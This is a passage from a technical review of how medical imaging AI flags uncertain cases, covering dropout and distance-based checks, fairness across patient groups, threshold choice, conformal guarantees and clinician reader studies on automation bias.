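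Other results are more encouraging. In *Automated Muscle Segmentation from Clinical CT using Bayesian U-Net* (2019), a network trained on only 20 CT scans still had higher uncertainty in the regions where it partly failed on an outside collection. Two 2026 studies tested using uncertainty to flag cases from other centres, but neither compared dropout with another method. *Robust multicentre detection and classification of colorectal liver metastases on CT* reports a balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) of 0.85 on the most certain 80% of patients and 0.51, no better than guessing, on the rest. In *Self-supervised 3D deep learning on preoperative contrast-enhanced computed tomography*, which predicts how far oesophageal cancer has spread to the lymph nodes, excluding the most uncertain 30% raised the AUC from 0.860 to about 0.905.

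A model can be accurate on most of the images it keeps and still miss many of the abnormal ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Prediction Across Endoscopic Domains* (2026) tested a model on images of the digestive tract at a resolution it had not trained on. When doctors took back the most uncertain 75% of the images, accuracy on the remaining quarter was 85%, compared with 68% on all images. Specificity in that quarter was 98.5%, but sensitivity was only 61%, so the software missed 39% of the abnormal images it kept, without flagging them. It had confidently labeled these images "normal", and confident "normal" answers are the ones a hospital would most like to leave unchecked.

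### Checking the scan instead of the answer

González and colleagues proposed checking whether a scan resembles the training scans. They published a first version in *Detecting when pre-trained nnU-Net models fail silently* (2021), when hospitals were trying out software from elsewhere on Covid patients.

Their method uses the numbers at the end of the network's encoder, where the scan is in its most compact form. It shrinks them to fewer than 10,000 per block of the scan and computes their average μ and covariance Σ, a table of how they vary together, over the training blocks. For a new block with numbers z, the score is the Mahalanobis distance:

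distance = (z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)

The covariance matters because some combinations of feature values are more unusual than others. Suppose two features each have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and nearly always rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.9. A block with values 2 and 2 gets a distance of 4.2. A block with values 2 and −2 is just as far from the average in a straight line, but gets a distance of 80 because one feature is high while the other is low. The method needs one ordinary run and no retraining.

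One study trained a network on 160 Covid scans and set each method's threshold to accept 95% of the training scans as familiar. For MC dropout, the uncertainty score was the standard deviation across 10 forward passes, averaged over the scan. The table shows how many unfamiliar scans each method still accepted.

| Unfamiliar scans | Passed by MC dropout | Passed by distance |
|---|---|---|
| Lung scans from two other collections | 79% | 4% |
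| Familiar scans with artificial artefacts | 100% | 45% |
| Familiar scans, stretched, rotated or shifted | 99% | 24% |
| Covid patients at another hospital | 58% | 14% |
| Patients there with other lung conditions | 90% | 18% |
| Spleen scans | 68% | 7% |
| Colon scans | 66% | 0% |

Dropout failed to flag two thirds of the scans of the wrong organ. On scans with artefacts its AUC was 0.22, so the damaged scans usually looked less uncertain than the originals. One possible reason is that the network found fewer lesions in them, so there were fewer edges and less variation to average. Results also varied widely between tasks. Dropout accepted every unfamiliar scan on hippocampus MRI but only 2% on prostate MRI. González and colleagues averaged over voxels, which is a weak way to use the passes, so dropout might have scored better than the table shows if they had used pairwise Dice.

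The distance check wrongly flagged many scans from other hospitals that the network had outlined well. Judging by the published error rates, it also flagged about 13% of the familiar test scans instead of the intended 5%, and about 74% with another network design. It gave similar scores to Covid patients and to patients with other lung conditions at the same hospital, although the outlines were much worse for the second group. It missed failures on familiar scans, such as when lesions were too small for the network, because those scans weren't unusual.

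A distance check therefore complements dropout. It can stop a scan of the wrong body part or from a very different machine before anyone looks at an outline. Comparing the outlines from the dropout passes can then pick out doubtful cases among the remaining scans. Zenk's benchmark is consistent with this, since its best detector of unfamiliar scans was mediocre at finding bad outlines.

### When flags help some patients more than others

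A shift can also affect only some of a hospital's patients. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) studied this in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, using five datasets, one of them chest X-rays. The X-ray task was to detect pleural effusion, fluid around the lung. Doctors often drain it through a chest tube, so a network can learn to look for the tube. The researchers arranged the training set to encourage this shortcut, and only 5,467 of its 112,100 X-rays showed an effusion without a tube or other device. These patients most need the software because they may not have been treated yet.

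In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 X-rays come from one patient group. The network gets 40 of them wrong and 90 of the other 900 wrong. The hospital then flags the 200 most uncertain X-rays.

| | Effusion, no tube | Everyone else | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-rays | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |
| Errors without flags | 40 (40%) | 90 (10%) | 130 (13%) |
| X-rays flagged | 20 | 180 | 200 |
| Errors among the flagged | 6 | 60 | 66 |
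| Errors among the unflagged | 34 of 80 (43%) | 30 of 720 (4%) | 64 of 800 (8%) |

Average accuracy on the unflagged X-rays rises from 87% to 92%, but accuracy in the group without a tube falls from 60% to 57.5%, and the gap between the groups grows from 30 percentage points to 38. With no tube in the image, the network confidently predicted "no effusion" for the 34 patients with untreated fluid, so it did not flag their X-rays. The X-rays it flagged for a clinician in this group were mostly ones it had classified correctly.

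Jones and colleagues found this kind of pattern in practice. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets as the models abstained more. The worst group's accuracy fell on one dataset (hair colour in photographs of celebrities). On three others, including the X-rays, it rose a little at some thresholds and fell at others. On the fifth, which compares pairs of sentences, abstaining on half the cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75%, but the next-worst group's rose from 77% to 95%. They repeated the experiments with MC dropout, using 10 passes, and the results were similar but slightly worse. On the X-rays, dropout helped the worst group even less than the softmax score did.

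They also proved a condition that flags must meet to do at least as well for the worst group, at every threshold, as a baseline that ignores group. The baseline removes the same numbers of right and wrong answers as the real flags, but picks them at random within each kind. The real flags must start by picking cases from each group in proportion to its error rate. In the example, the group without a tube has four times the error rate of everyone else, so it would need at least four times the flag rate, but it was flagged at the same rate.

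Jones and colleagues had some success with a training method that minimises the loss of whichever group is doing worst. The groups then had similar accuracy before any cases were flagged, and flagging helped all of them. But the method requires each training patient's group to be known, and it may not carry over to other tasks. *Fair and Calibrated Toxicity Detection with Robust Training and Abstention* (2026) reports that, on abusive online comments, abstaining hardly helped any group after such training.

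Mehta, Shui and Arbel (2023) got a more hopeful result with ordinary training in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*. They classified skin lesions with an ensemble of dropout networks and compared patients under 60 with older ones. Removing the uncertain predictions narrowed the gap in accuracy, because the group with more errors also had more uncertainty. When they trained on equal numbers from both age groups, the gap was smaller at first, but overall accuracy was lower and the gap widened as they removed uncertain cases. These results may differ from Jones's because of the groups compared. Age makes some lesions harder to classify, which can raise uncertainty, whereas a missing chest tube leads the model to make a confident error.

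### Age, sex and ethnicity

Flagging uncertain predictions can work better for some patient groups than others, even when accuracy is nearly equal. *Data-Driven Priors for Uncertainty-Aware Risk Prediction of Clinical Deterioration using Multimodal Data* (2026) reports an ordinary AUROC of 0.824 for patients aged 18 to 45 and 0.832 for those over 60. With abstention taken into account, the figures were 0.723 and 0.863. The new method improved results for both groups, but the gap between them on this second measure was 0.14, compared with 0.07 for the older model.

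The direction of such differences is hard to predict. *Generating crossmodal gene expression from cancer histopathology improves multimodal AI predictions* (2025) measures uncertainty by how many answers the model could not rule out. Tumour grade predictions were more uncertain for men with brain or kidney cancer, while survival predictions were more uncertain for women with brain cancer and men with kidney cancer. In the Dutch breast screening simulation, younger women with dense breasts more often got an uncertain score.

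Using one threshold for all patients can also cause differences between groups. Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026), in *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, tested 133 models on more than 700,000 images. In the two hospitals that recorded race, none of the 117 chest X-ray models ranked patients significantly better for one race than another, but the groups' error rates differed once a single threshold turned scores into diagnoses. *Deep Learning Estimation of Forced Expiratory Volume in One Second/Forced Vital Capacity* (2026) gives a possible example, a model that detects obstructed airways from chest X-rays. Its sensitivity was 32 percentage points lower in Asian than in White patients, and its specificity was 14 points higher. If one group's scores all run lower, flagging patients whose scores are close to 0.5 will pick the wrong ones in that group, as may have happened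 across all patients in Leibig's retina study.

Sending more patients from one group to a clinician may give them better care, so it is not automatically unfair to them. But *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that it puts groups through different processes, which can matter under discrimination law.

### A check at each site

A supplier's figures for flagging may not hold at a new hospital. In *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025) tested cut-offs for calling a mammogram suspicious, using three AI systems and mammograms from three Swedish regions. With a cut-off chosen on images from Philips machines, the systems found 13% to 33% fewer cancers on images from GE machines than with a cut-off chosen on GE images. With a cut-off chosen on GE images, they found 11% to 33% more cancers on Philips images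 than with one chosen on Philips images, but raised 63% to 442% more false alarms. A flag threshold is also a cut-off on a number computed from the image, so its results can change between machines in the same way.

The flag rate is the easy thing to check, because a hospital can run the software on past scans without asking an expert to label them. It needs to do so for each group of patients. *The Margin Knows the Background* (2026) sets out why with a formula:

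overall coverage = sum over groups of (group's share of patients × group's coverage)

An overall coverage of 80% could mean 85% for nine tenths of the patients and 35% for the rest.

By itself, a normal flag rate is weak evidence that a model still works. In the chest tube example, both groups had the same 20% flag rate. On González's damaged scans, there would probably have been fewer dropout flags as the outlines got worse.

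Someone also has to count the errors in unflagged cases. If an expert checks 150 at random and finds none, the true error rate among all unflagged cases is probably below 2%. Thirty error-free cases from a smaller group of patients can only show that the group's rate is probably below about 10%. Random checks also include too few cases of rare diseases to measure errors on them well. In the Dutch simulation, about 10 in every 1,000 mammograms that the software was certain about showed cancer, so a random 150 would include one or two. To find out how many cancers the software would confidently miss, a hospital has to run it on past patients known to have had cancer.

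## How is the flagging threshold set, and what can be guaranteed?

A threshold turns an uncertainty score into a flag. The scale of a dropout score depends on how the network and the software are set up, so a team has to find its threshold by running the software on cases with known correct answers.

### Choosing a threshold

In a made-up example, a hospital has 500 past scans with expert answers, and the model gets 40 wrong. Staff sort the scans by the model's uncertainty and count how many of the 40 errors they would catch by reviewing the most uncertain scans.

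| Scans flagged | Errors caught | Errors missed | Error rate among unflagged scans | Extra reviews per extra error caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 8.0% | – |
| 50 (10%) | 18 | 22 | 4.9% | 2.8 |
| 100 (20%) | 27 | 13 | 3.3% | 5.6 |
| 150 (30%) | 32 | 8 | 2.3% | 10 |
| 250 (50%) | 37 | 3 | 1.2% | 20 |

A clinic that can review only a fifth of its scans would put the threshold at the score of the 100th most uncertain scan. A clinic that wants an error rate below 2.5% among the unflagged scans has to flag 30%. Staff can also choose the threshold by deciding how many extra reviews they would accept to catch one more error. If they would accept 15, they should flag 30%, where catching one more error takes 10 reviews, but not 50%, where it takes 20.

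Published targets for catching errors can be modest. *Automated HER2 Scoring with Uncertainty Quantification Using Lensfree Holography and Deep Learning* describes a model that grades tissue for HER2, a protein that some cancer drugs target. The team divided the model's confidence without dropout by the standard deviation of 256 dropout passes, so a low value means an unstable answer. They used validation samples to choose a separate cut-off for each of the four grades, from 11.6 to 21.2. They aimed to catch more than 30% of the errors while keeping as many correct answers as possible, which could leave almost 70% of the errors unflagged.

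The cases used to choose a threshold can't also show how well it works. In the invented example, the hospital could keep flagging scans until it had caught all 40 errors. The unflagged scans would then contain no errors, but only because the hospital chose the threshold to get that result. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift*, avoided this by splitting their patients into three groups, using one to adjust the model to how common the outcome was, one to set thresholds and one to count the errors.

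A threshold set on one dataset can still be useful on another. *Uncertainty-informed deep learning models enable high-confidence predictions for digital histopathology* describes a model that tells two kinds of lung cancer apart on microscope slides. The team set dropout thresholds on the training data and applied them unchanged to two large outside datasets, where the confident predictions were more accurate than predictions made without uncertainty. This doesn't show that the error rate stayed the same as on the original data, which is the guarantee a hospital would want.

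### Flagging pixels, regions or whole scans

In segmentation, software can flag single pixels as well as whole scans. *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, by Saket Maganti, compares rules for doing this. Maganti trained a U-Net to trace blood vessels in photographs of the retina, and measured uncertainty with either 30 dropout passes or test-time augmentation on six flipped or rotated versions of each image. The study tested three rules on 20 images:

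- A fixed threshold is the same for every image.
- An image-adaptive threshold flags the same share of pixels in every image, in this case the most uncertain quarter.
- The confidence-aware rule multiplies the uncertainty by 1 − 2 × |p − 0.5|, where p is the average probability that the pixel is a vessel. A pixel gets a high score only if it is uncertain and its probability is close to 0.5.

| Uncertainty from | Rule | Pixels flagged | Error rate on the other pixels | Share of all errors flagged |
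|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dropout | Fixed | 33.4% | 4.8% | 51% |
| Dropout | Image-adaptive | 25.0% | 3.8% | 57% |
| Dropout | Confidence-aware | 10.9% | 3.4% | 54% |
| Augmentation | Fixed | 13.2% | 2.9% | 61% |
| Augmentation | Image-adaptive | 25.0% | 1.3% | 85% |
| Augmentation | Confidence-aware | 12.1% | 2.9% | 60% |

Without flags, the error rate was 6.6% with dropout and 6.4% with augmentation. Maganti reports that the best pairing removed about 80% of errors while deferring 25% of pixels to a person. The 80% is the fall in the error rate on the remaining pixels, from 6.4% to 1.3%. Because there are also fewer of those pixels, the flagged quarter contained about 85% of the errors, calculated from the published rates.

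Augmentation separated wrong pixels from right ones with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.722 for dropout, and ran 3.1 times faster. The flagging rule also mattered. With the same dropout passes, the confidence-aware rule flagged a third as many pixels as the fixed threshold and caught slightly more errors. Unlike the fixed threshold, it also uses the average probability, which is usually close to the score from an ordinary run.

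This comparison covers one small task, and augmentation's lead over dropout is uncertain. Maganti chose the thresholds on only four images. The network applies dropout just before the final layer, which is a weak version of the method. In a separate comparison of pass counts, the same paper reports an AUROC of 0.838 for 30-pass dropout, which would shrink the gap from 0.16 to 0.04.

An image-adaptive threshold suits a fixed review budget, but it flags a quarter of every image however accurate the segmentation is, so it can't show which images need attention. It can also become much less effective when the images change. When Maganti added slight noise and blur, the rule cut the error rate by only 8%, compared with 46% on clean images.

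Scattered pixels may not suit a human reviewer. Flagging a quarter of a 512 × 512 image marks about 65,000 pixels, and nearly four in five of those flagged by the best pairing were already correct. Someone fixing a vessel would redraw a stretch of it rather than judge pixels one at a time. No clinician tried the flags in this study. Paul, Shovo and Lee (2026), in *Region-aware error triage for medical image segmentation with groupwise conformal risk control*, measured how broken up the flagged areas were in outlines of skin lesions. On average, their software flagged 11.4% of an image in 4.7 separate patches. Widening the patches by two pixels merged some of them, which lowered the average to 2.9 patches but raised the flagged area to 15.3%.

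Flagging whole scans avoids this problem, but the reviewer then has to find the error without help. A hospital could use one threshold to choose which scans to review and another to highlight regions within them, but it would need to validate each threshold separately.

### Why rescaling the scores changes little

If a model is overconfident, a common remedy is temperature scaling, which Guo and colleagues recommended in their paper on overconfident networks. It divides all the raw scores by one number, the temperature T, before softmax:

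scaled score of class k = exp(z_k ÷ T) ÷ (sum of exp(z_j ÷ T) over all classes j)

The team chooses the temperature T that minimizes the training loss function on validation cases. A temperature above 1 lowers confidence. With T = 2, a softmax score of 0.98 becomes 0.88 and 0.90 becomes 0.75.

With two classes, every score moves towards 0.5, but the order of the scores stays the same. The case that scored 0.98 still scores higher than the case that scored 0.90, so a threshold adjusted in the same way as the scores flags exactly the same cases. If the team forgets to adjust the threshold, the flags change. For example, a rule that flags cases scoring below 0.80 would now flag the case that originally scored 0.90.

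With three or more classes, temperature scaling can slightly change how cases rank by top softmax score. Raw scores of 2, 0 and 0 give a top score of 0.79, and raw scores of 1.2, 0 and −10 give 0.77. With T = 2 these become 0.58 and 0.64, so the two cases swap places. Such swaps mostly affect cases whose scores were already close.

In Maganti's vessel results, temperature scaling left the AUROCs for both dropout and augmentation unchanged. The fitted temperatures were about 1.2 for dropout and 1.35 for augmentation. Scaling slightly raised the expected calibration error, from 0.035 to 0.043 for dropout and to 0.039 for augmentation. It is still worth trying when a clinician reads the probabilities, but it can't improve a poor ranking.

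### Conformal prediction

A threshold from validation data comes with no guarantee about future cases. Conformal prediction adds one by adjusting the threshold for the size of the validation set, which is then called the calibration set. It works with any trained model:

1. Collect n cases with known diagnoses that the model did not train on.
2. For each case, calculate 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct diagnosis. A high value means that the model did badly.
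3. Choose a tolerated miss rate α. Sort the n values from low to high and take the k-th as the cut-off, where k is (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up.
4. For a new case, calculate 1 minus the probability of each possible diagnosis, and list the diagnoses at or below the cut-off.
5. If the list contains exactly one diagnosis, accept it. Otherwise, flag the case.

Suppose nine calibration scans have these values:

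0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.08, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.55, 0.90

If the hospital tolerates a miss rate of 20%, k is 10 × 0.8 = 8, and the eighth value is 0.55. A diagnosis then goes on the list if its probability is at least 0.45. A new scan with 0.90 for "diseased" and 0.10 for "healthy" gets one diagnosis, while a scan with 0.52 and 0.48 gets both and goes to a clinician. At a tolerated rate of 10%, the cut-off is the ninth value, 0.90, and every scan with a probability between 0.10 and 0.90 is flagged. At 5%, k would be 10, but there are only nine values, so the method has to list every diagnosis for every patient.

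The method works because a new scan from the same source is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of the ten scans, so it has an 8 in 10 chance of falling in the first eight. This requires the new scan and the calibration scans to be exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would not change their joint probability distribution. It requires no assumption about the model or whether its probabilities are accurate.

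The list is guaranteed to contain the true diagnosis for at least 80% of comparable future patients, on average. Conformal papers call this share "coverage", which is different from the share of cases that are not flagged.

### What the guarantee leaves out

The guarantee does not cover the accuracy of the unflagged cases. In *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification*, Mehrtens, Bucher and Brinker (2025) give an example with two diagnoses and a 10% miss rate. One system gives a single correct diagnosis to 80% of patients, a single wrong one to 10%, and both to 10%. Another gives both diagnoses to 90% and a single wrong one to 10%. Both systems meet the guarantee, but among unflagged patients, those given a single diagnosis, the error rate is 11% for the first system and 100% for the second. Mehrtens and colleagues therefore advise against using conformal prediction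 to choose which answers to accept.

Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes a test on brain tumours in which software picked out patients with a particular mutation, aiming for at most 5% wrong calls. With ordinary conformal prediction, 9.6% of the calls were wrong. With a method that directly controls errors among the selected patients, 4.6% were wrong.

The error rate can be much higher for patients with the disease than for patients on average. Li and colleagues tested whether software could safely clear some lung cancer patients to go home without review. The event to predict was death within two years, which occurred in 28 of the 123 patients. After an adjustment for how common deaths were, the list of possible outcomes contained the true one for 91% of patients, just above the 90% target. But the software cleared 39% of the patients who went on to die. The survivors, who were the majority,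 largely determined the cut-off.

Setting a separate cut-off for each outcome fixes this in principle. In Li's test it reduced the share of deaths cleared to under 2%, but only by sending 96% of patients to review. Guaranteeing a miss rate of at most 10% requires at least nine calibration patients with the event, but the calibration groups had about seven on average. Mehrtens and colleagues found a similar imbalance in photographs of skin lesions, where the method exceeded its target on ordinary moles but fell short on melanoma.

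The guarantee no longer applies when the patient population shifts. Mehrtens and colleagues calibrated a model on tissue slides from three clinics, and the guaranteed rate did not hold at two others. It held again after they recalibrated on 1,000 images from those two clinics. A change in how common a disease is can also invalidate the guarantee, even if the images look the same. *Uncertainty-Aware AI-Assisted Diabetic Retinopathy Grading from Fundus Images with Ordinal Conformal Prediction* acknowledges both limits and reports measured results separately for each disease grade and for an outside dataset.

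### Guaranteeing the unflagged cases

Another method can give hospitals a guarantee about the cases they accept. In *Conformal Triage for Medical Imaging AI Deployment*, Angelopoulos, Pomerantz and colleagues sorted head CT scans into low risk, high risk and uncertain. For each candidate threshold, they counted the wrong answers among the local calibration scans that the software would accept. They worked out the highest error rate that was plausible given that count, and allowed the threshold only if this rate was below the tolerated one.

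The target was for at least 90% of high-risk labels and 95% of low-risk labels to be correct. The software marked 14% of scans as uncertain and produced 8 false alarms, compared with 233 for a single cut-off that met the same low-risk target. The calibration set had 3,000 scans.

The low-risk guarantee failed on a second set of 827 scans that a senior neuroradiologist had labelled carefully. The calibration labels came from routine radiology reports, which had probably missed some abnormalities. This kind of guarantee covers only agreement with the calibration labels, even where those labels are wrong.

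None of these methods needs dropout. *Interpretable Deep Learning Framework for Improved Disease Classification in Medical Imaging* (2025) combines the two and finds that images with higher dropout entropy got longer lists of possible diagnoses. The lists came from the probability of the true class, so the guarantee did not depend on dropout entropy. A team could instead use a dropout score to choose which cases to accept, as in the CT method. The guarantee would hold however bad the score was, but a bad score would send more cases to review.

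### Conformal risk control for outlines

An outline is usually partly right, so a guarantee about "the correct answer" doesn't fit it well. Conformal risk control replaces it with a loss between 0 and 1 for each scan, such as the share of wrong pixels that the flags fail to cover. Lowering the uncertainty threshold flags more pixels, which can only reduce this loss. The method picks the highest threshold that satisfies:

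(sum of the losses on the n calibration scans + 1) ÷ (n + 1) ≤ α

The extra 1 is the loss for the next patient's scan, assuming that scan is a complete miss. Here is an invented example with nine calibration scans and a tolerated loss of 20%.

| Flag pixels with uncertainty above | Sum of the nine losses | Plain average | Average with the extra 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.3 | 26% | 33% |
| 0.3 | 1.4 | 16% | 24% |
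| 0.2 | 0.9 | 10% | 19% |
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 4% | 14% |

The plain average would allow a threshold of 0.3, but the rule requires 0.2. With 900 scans, the extra 1 would make almost no difference.

Paul and colleagues applied this rule, with a 20% target, to outlines of skin lesions and of breast lesions on ultrasound. The flags met the target overall, missing 18% of the wrong pixels in both. But most errors lie along the predicted edge, where a reviewer would look anyway. The flags missed more of the errors that were over five pixels from that edge, 32% on skin and 36% on ultrasound. Errors this far from the edge include false tumours and lesions that the network missed. Using separate thresholds for the edge and for everything else reduced these misses to 19% and 21%, but increased the flagged area from 9.8% to 11.4% of the image on skin and from 15.1% to 20.0% on ultrasound.

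The 20% target applies to the average over possible calibration sets as well as patients. When Paul and colleagues repeatedly reshuffled their calibration and test images, the loss away from the edge averaged 19% but exceeded 20% in over 40% of the reshuffles. A hospital calibrates only once, so it could easily get a threshold that misses the target. They also tried a stricter rule that limits how many individual images exceed the target. It flagged 24% of the image on skin and 39% on ultrasound, and they considered the ultrasound figure too much to review.

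The guarantee holds even for a poor uncertainty score, but a poor score means more of the image is flagged for review. The separate thresholds had to flag 16.9% of the average skin image when the score was the network's own entropy, against 11.2% when it came from a second network trained to predict errors. Paul and colleagues did not test dropout because their network had none. No threshold could help much with lesions that the network missed entirely and that had very low uncertainty scores.

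Adhikary, Chabi and Mastmeyer (2026), in *Bound-Aware Per-Organ Recall Risk Control for Multi-Organ CT Segmentation*, used the same family of methods to change the outline itself, lowering the probability at which a voxel counts as part of an organ until the network missed at most 10% of the organ on average. The limit held on scans from the original collection, but on 163 scans from another collection the network exceeded it for 7 of 12 organs and missed 30% of the duodenum, up from 6%. The adrenal glands met the limit only because their threshold was zero, so the software marked the entire scan as adrenal gland.

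Calibration data can also help adjust outlines. *Conformal Lesion Segmentation for 3D Medical Images* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) sets the threshold so that the share of a lesion missed stays within a tolerance for most scans. *Conformal Prediction for Image Segmentation Using Morphological Prediction Sets* (Mossina and Friedrich, 2025) adds a margin around the predicted outline, a method that doesn't need predicted probabilities. Wider outlines include more healthy tissue. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) reduces this problem by accounting for the guarantee during training, which cut false positives on images of bowel polyps by 23% to 42%.

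Recalibrating on local data can restore the guarantee at a new site. Paul and colleagues' thresholds failed on an outside set of skin images, but recalibrating on 100 local images brought the average loss back below 20%. Adhikary and colleagues recovered useful thresholds for six organs with 25 local scans. A looser rule that controls only the average needed just 10 to 15 scans. But even with 25 scans, that rule left up to 17% of individual patients above the 10% limit, and in the worst cases the network missed almost the whole organ.

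### How many cases a claim needs

If a hospital finds no errors in n unflagged cases, it can be 95% confident that the true error rate among unflagged cases is below about 3 ÷ n. This is the rate p at which the chance of seeing no errors in n cases, (1 − p)ⁿ, equals 5%. A hospital therefore needs 300 unflagged cases without an error to claim a rate below 1%, and 3,000 to claim a rate below 0.1%.

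Those counts include only unflagged cases. At 70% coverage, getting 300 unflagged cases requires about 430 cases in total, and getting 3,000 requires about 4,300. An expert has to provide a correct answer for every unflagged case, and the threshold has to be fixed beforehand.

The number of cases needed also depends on the kind of guarantee. The table gives the minimum for each claim, assuming the model makes no errors on those cases. The first row follows from the extra 1 in the conformal risk control formula, and *Anatomically-aware conformal prediction for medical image segmentation with random walks* (2026) gives the same minimum, 1 ÷ α − 1.

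| Guarantee | Error rate of 10% | 5% | 1% | 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On average only | 9 | 19 | 99 | 999 |
| With 90% confidence | 22 | 45 | 230 | 2,302 |
| With 95% confidence | 29 | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |

Real tests need more cases, because some errors will turn up. To claim with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 1%, a hospital needs about 475 unflagged cases if it finds one error, 630 if it finds two and 775 if it finds three. A good system can also fail a small test by chance. If its true error rate is 0.5%, it has only a 22% chance of making no errors in 300 cases.

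The count should be of patients, because images of the same person tend to share the same errors. The ultrasound images used by Paul and colleagues came without patient identifiers, so they could not check this and had to assume the images were independent.

The error limit also has to suit the disease. In the Dutch breast screening simulation, only about 1% of the women whose mammograms the model was certain about had cancer. Clearing all of these women would have given an error rate of about 1%, so a 1% limit is nearly worthless. Even with a 0.1% limit, the software could miss about one in ten of those cancers if all its errors were missed cancers.

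## What do clinicians do when a case is flagged?

A threshold only decides which cases go to a clinician. Patient safety also depends on how clinicians handle the flagged and unflagged cases. Simulations such as the Dutch breast screening study had to make assumptions about this, but several teams have now tested it with real readers.

### Telling clinicians that the model has deferred

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, recruited 259 clinicians who treat hospital patients in nine US states. Each clinician read nine written cases of acute respiratory failure, with a chest X-ray and test results, and decided whether to treat the patient for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive lung disease. A patient could have any combination of the three. The first three cases came without AI. In the other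 six, about half of the clinicians saw an AI score for every condition, even when the score was wrong. The rest saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores.

The table covers only the conditions the AI got wrong, plus a few correct predictions that the team withheld to make the flags less perfect.

| | No AI | AI prediction shown | "The model defers to you" |
|---|---|---|---|
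| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated for a condition they did not have | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Not treated for a condition they had | 31% | 41% | 42% |

The message prevented the extra unnecessary treatments but none of the extra missed ones. Of every 100 patients who needed treatment, about 11 more went without it than when clinicians worked alone. That increase was statistically significant, while the fall in overall accuracy from 62% to 55% was not. For this illness, missing a treatment may do more harm than giving an unnecessary one.

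Clinicians had to tick a box confirming that a deferral expressed no opinion about the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suspect that some still took it to mean the AI had found nothing. Another possible reason for the rise in missed treatments is that conditions with a visible score came to mind more easily. Experience with decision support software may help, since missed treatments rose by only 2 percentage points among the 78 clinicians who had used it before, against 13 for the others. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the team did not test the difference statistically.

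These flags were also far more accurate than any uncertainty score, because the team used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. The message replaced every wrong prediction, and only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. With dropout flags, clinicians would see the message in place of more correct predictions and would see some wrong predictions with no warning.

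An earlier experiment was more favourable to flags. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021), Bondi, Koster and colleagues showed 198 members of the public 80 photographs from wildlife cameras and asked whether each contained an animal. A model had deferred on all 80, and the team chose them so that the model's own guess was right on half. Participants were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% when they knew only that the model had deferred. The team attributes the difference to people inferring that the photograph was hard and concentrating more.

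Showing the model's guess made people less accurate on the photographs that the model got wrong. Participants who saw the guess without the deferral message were right on 41.9% of these, which is worse than chance, compared with about 51% in the other conditions. Software that flags an uncertain diagnosis might therefore do better to hide the diagnosis until the clinician has made their own. An outline is harder to hide because the clinician needs it as a starting point for editing.

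The two experiments differ in ways that could explain their results. Bondi's participants answered one yes-or-no question and saw nothing from the model when it only deferred, whereas Jabbour's clinicians saw scores for some conditions and a gap for others. Software that grades a retinal photograph for one disease is closer to Bondi's setup, while software that lists several findings on a chest X-ray is closer to Jabbour's. In the chest X-ray case, a flag could be worded to state that the model has not ruled the condition out. Jabbour and colleagues tested only one wording, so whether this would help is unknown.

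### Mammograms in three zones

Kim, Kim, Bahl and Do presented a reader study at RSNA's 2026 conference, which ended on December 3. Their software puts each mammogram into one of three zones. In the rule-in zone a positive AI result is reliable, in the rule-out zone a negative one is, and in the uncertain zone the software suggests that radiologists rely on their own assessment. Hall (2026), in *Can an Emerging AI Framework Reduce Potential Automation Bias*, reports these averages:

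| | Unaided | Standard AI | AI with three zones |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 61.7% | 73.3% | 95% |
| Negative predictive value | 66.4% | 71.1% | 94.6% |

Negative predictive value is the share of cleared women who do not have cancer. Specificity and AUC did not differ significantly between reading with and without AI. The summary line of Hall's article gives the 95% figure as 93%.

The test set must have had a far higher share of cancers than a screening population. In ordinary screening, where about 1% of women have cancer, a reader who misses 38% of cancers still has a negative predictive value above 99%. For that value to be 66.4% at the same miss rate, between 40% and 57% of the cases must have been cancers, if specificity was at least 50%. Radiologists may read differently when about half the cases are cancers than when 1% are.

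The study was probably small too. The three sensitivities equal 37/60, 44/60 and 57/60, so they could come from as few as 60 readings of cancers, such as three radiologists reading 20 cancers each. A 33-point rise in sensitivity at similar specificity would normally raise the AUC, so the study may have had too little data to show a significant difference in AUC. Bahl told Hall that the framework needs larger reader studies and validation in diverse screening populations.

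The advice to rely on one's own judgement can't explain most of the gain. If radiologists found 61.7% of the cancers in the uncertain zone, as they did unaided overall, that zone held at most 13% of the cancers, even if they caught every cancer in the other two zones. Most of the improvement must then have come from cases where the software was confident and right, unless the uncertain label made radiologists look much harder. Either few cancers were in the rule-out zone, or radiologists found them despite the label. A hospital where the software puts more cancers in that zone could get a very different result. The article does not say how the software measured uncertainty, so the study supports showing radiologists how reliable the output is, but it isn't evidence for dropout.

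### When the software is silent

A silent failure reaches the clinician with no flag, and often with no mark on the image. In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), from Yan Chen's group at the University of Nottingham, studied how clinicians respond to such failures. They asked 10 readers from the British screening programme, with a median of 14 years' experience, to read 60 mammograms without AI. At least six weeks later, the readers read the same cases with a commercial AI product, which marked every region it scored at 10 or more out of 100. The team picked the cases so that the AI missed the cancer in 14 and marked something harmless in another 14.

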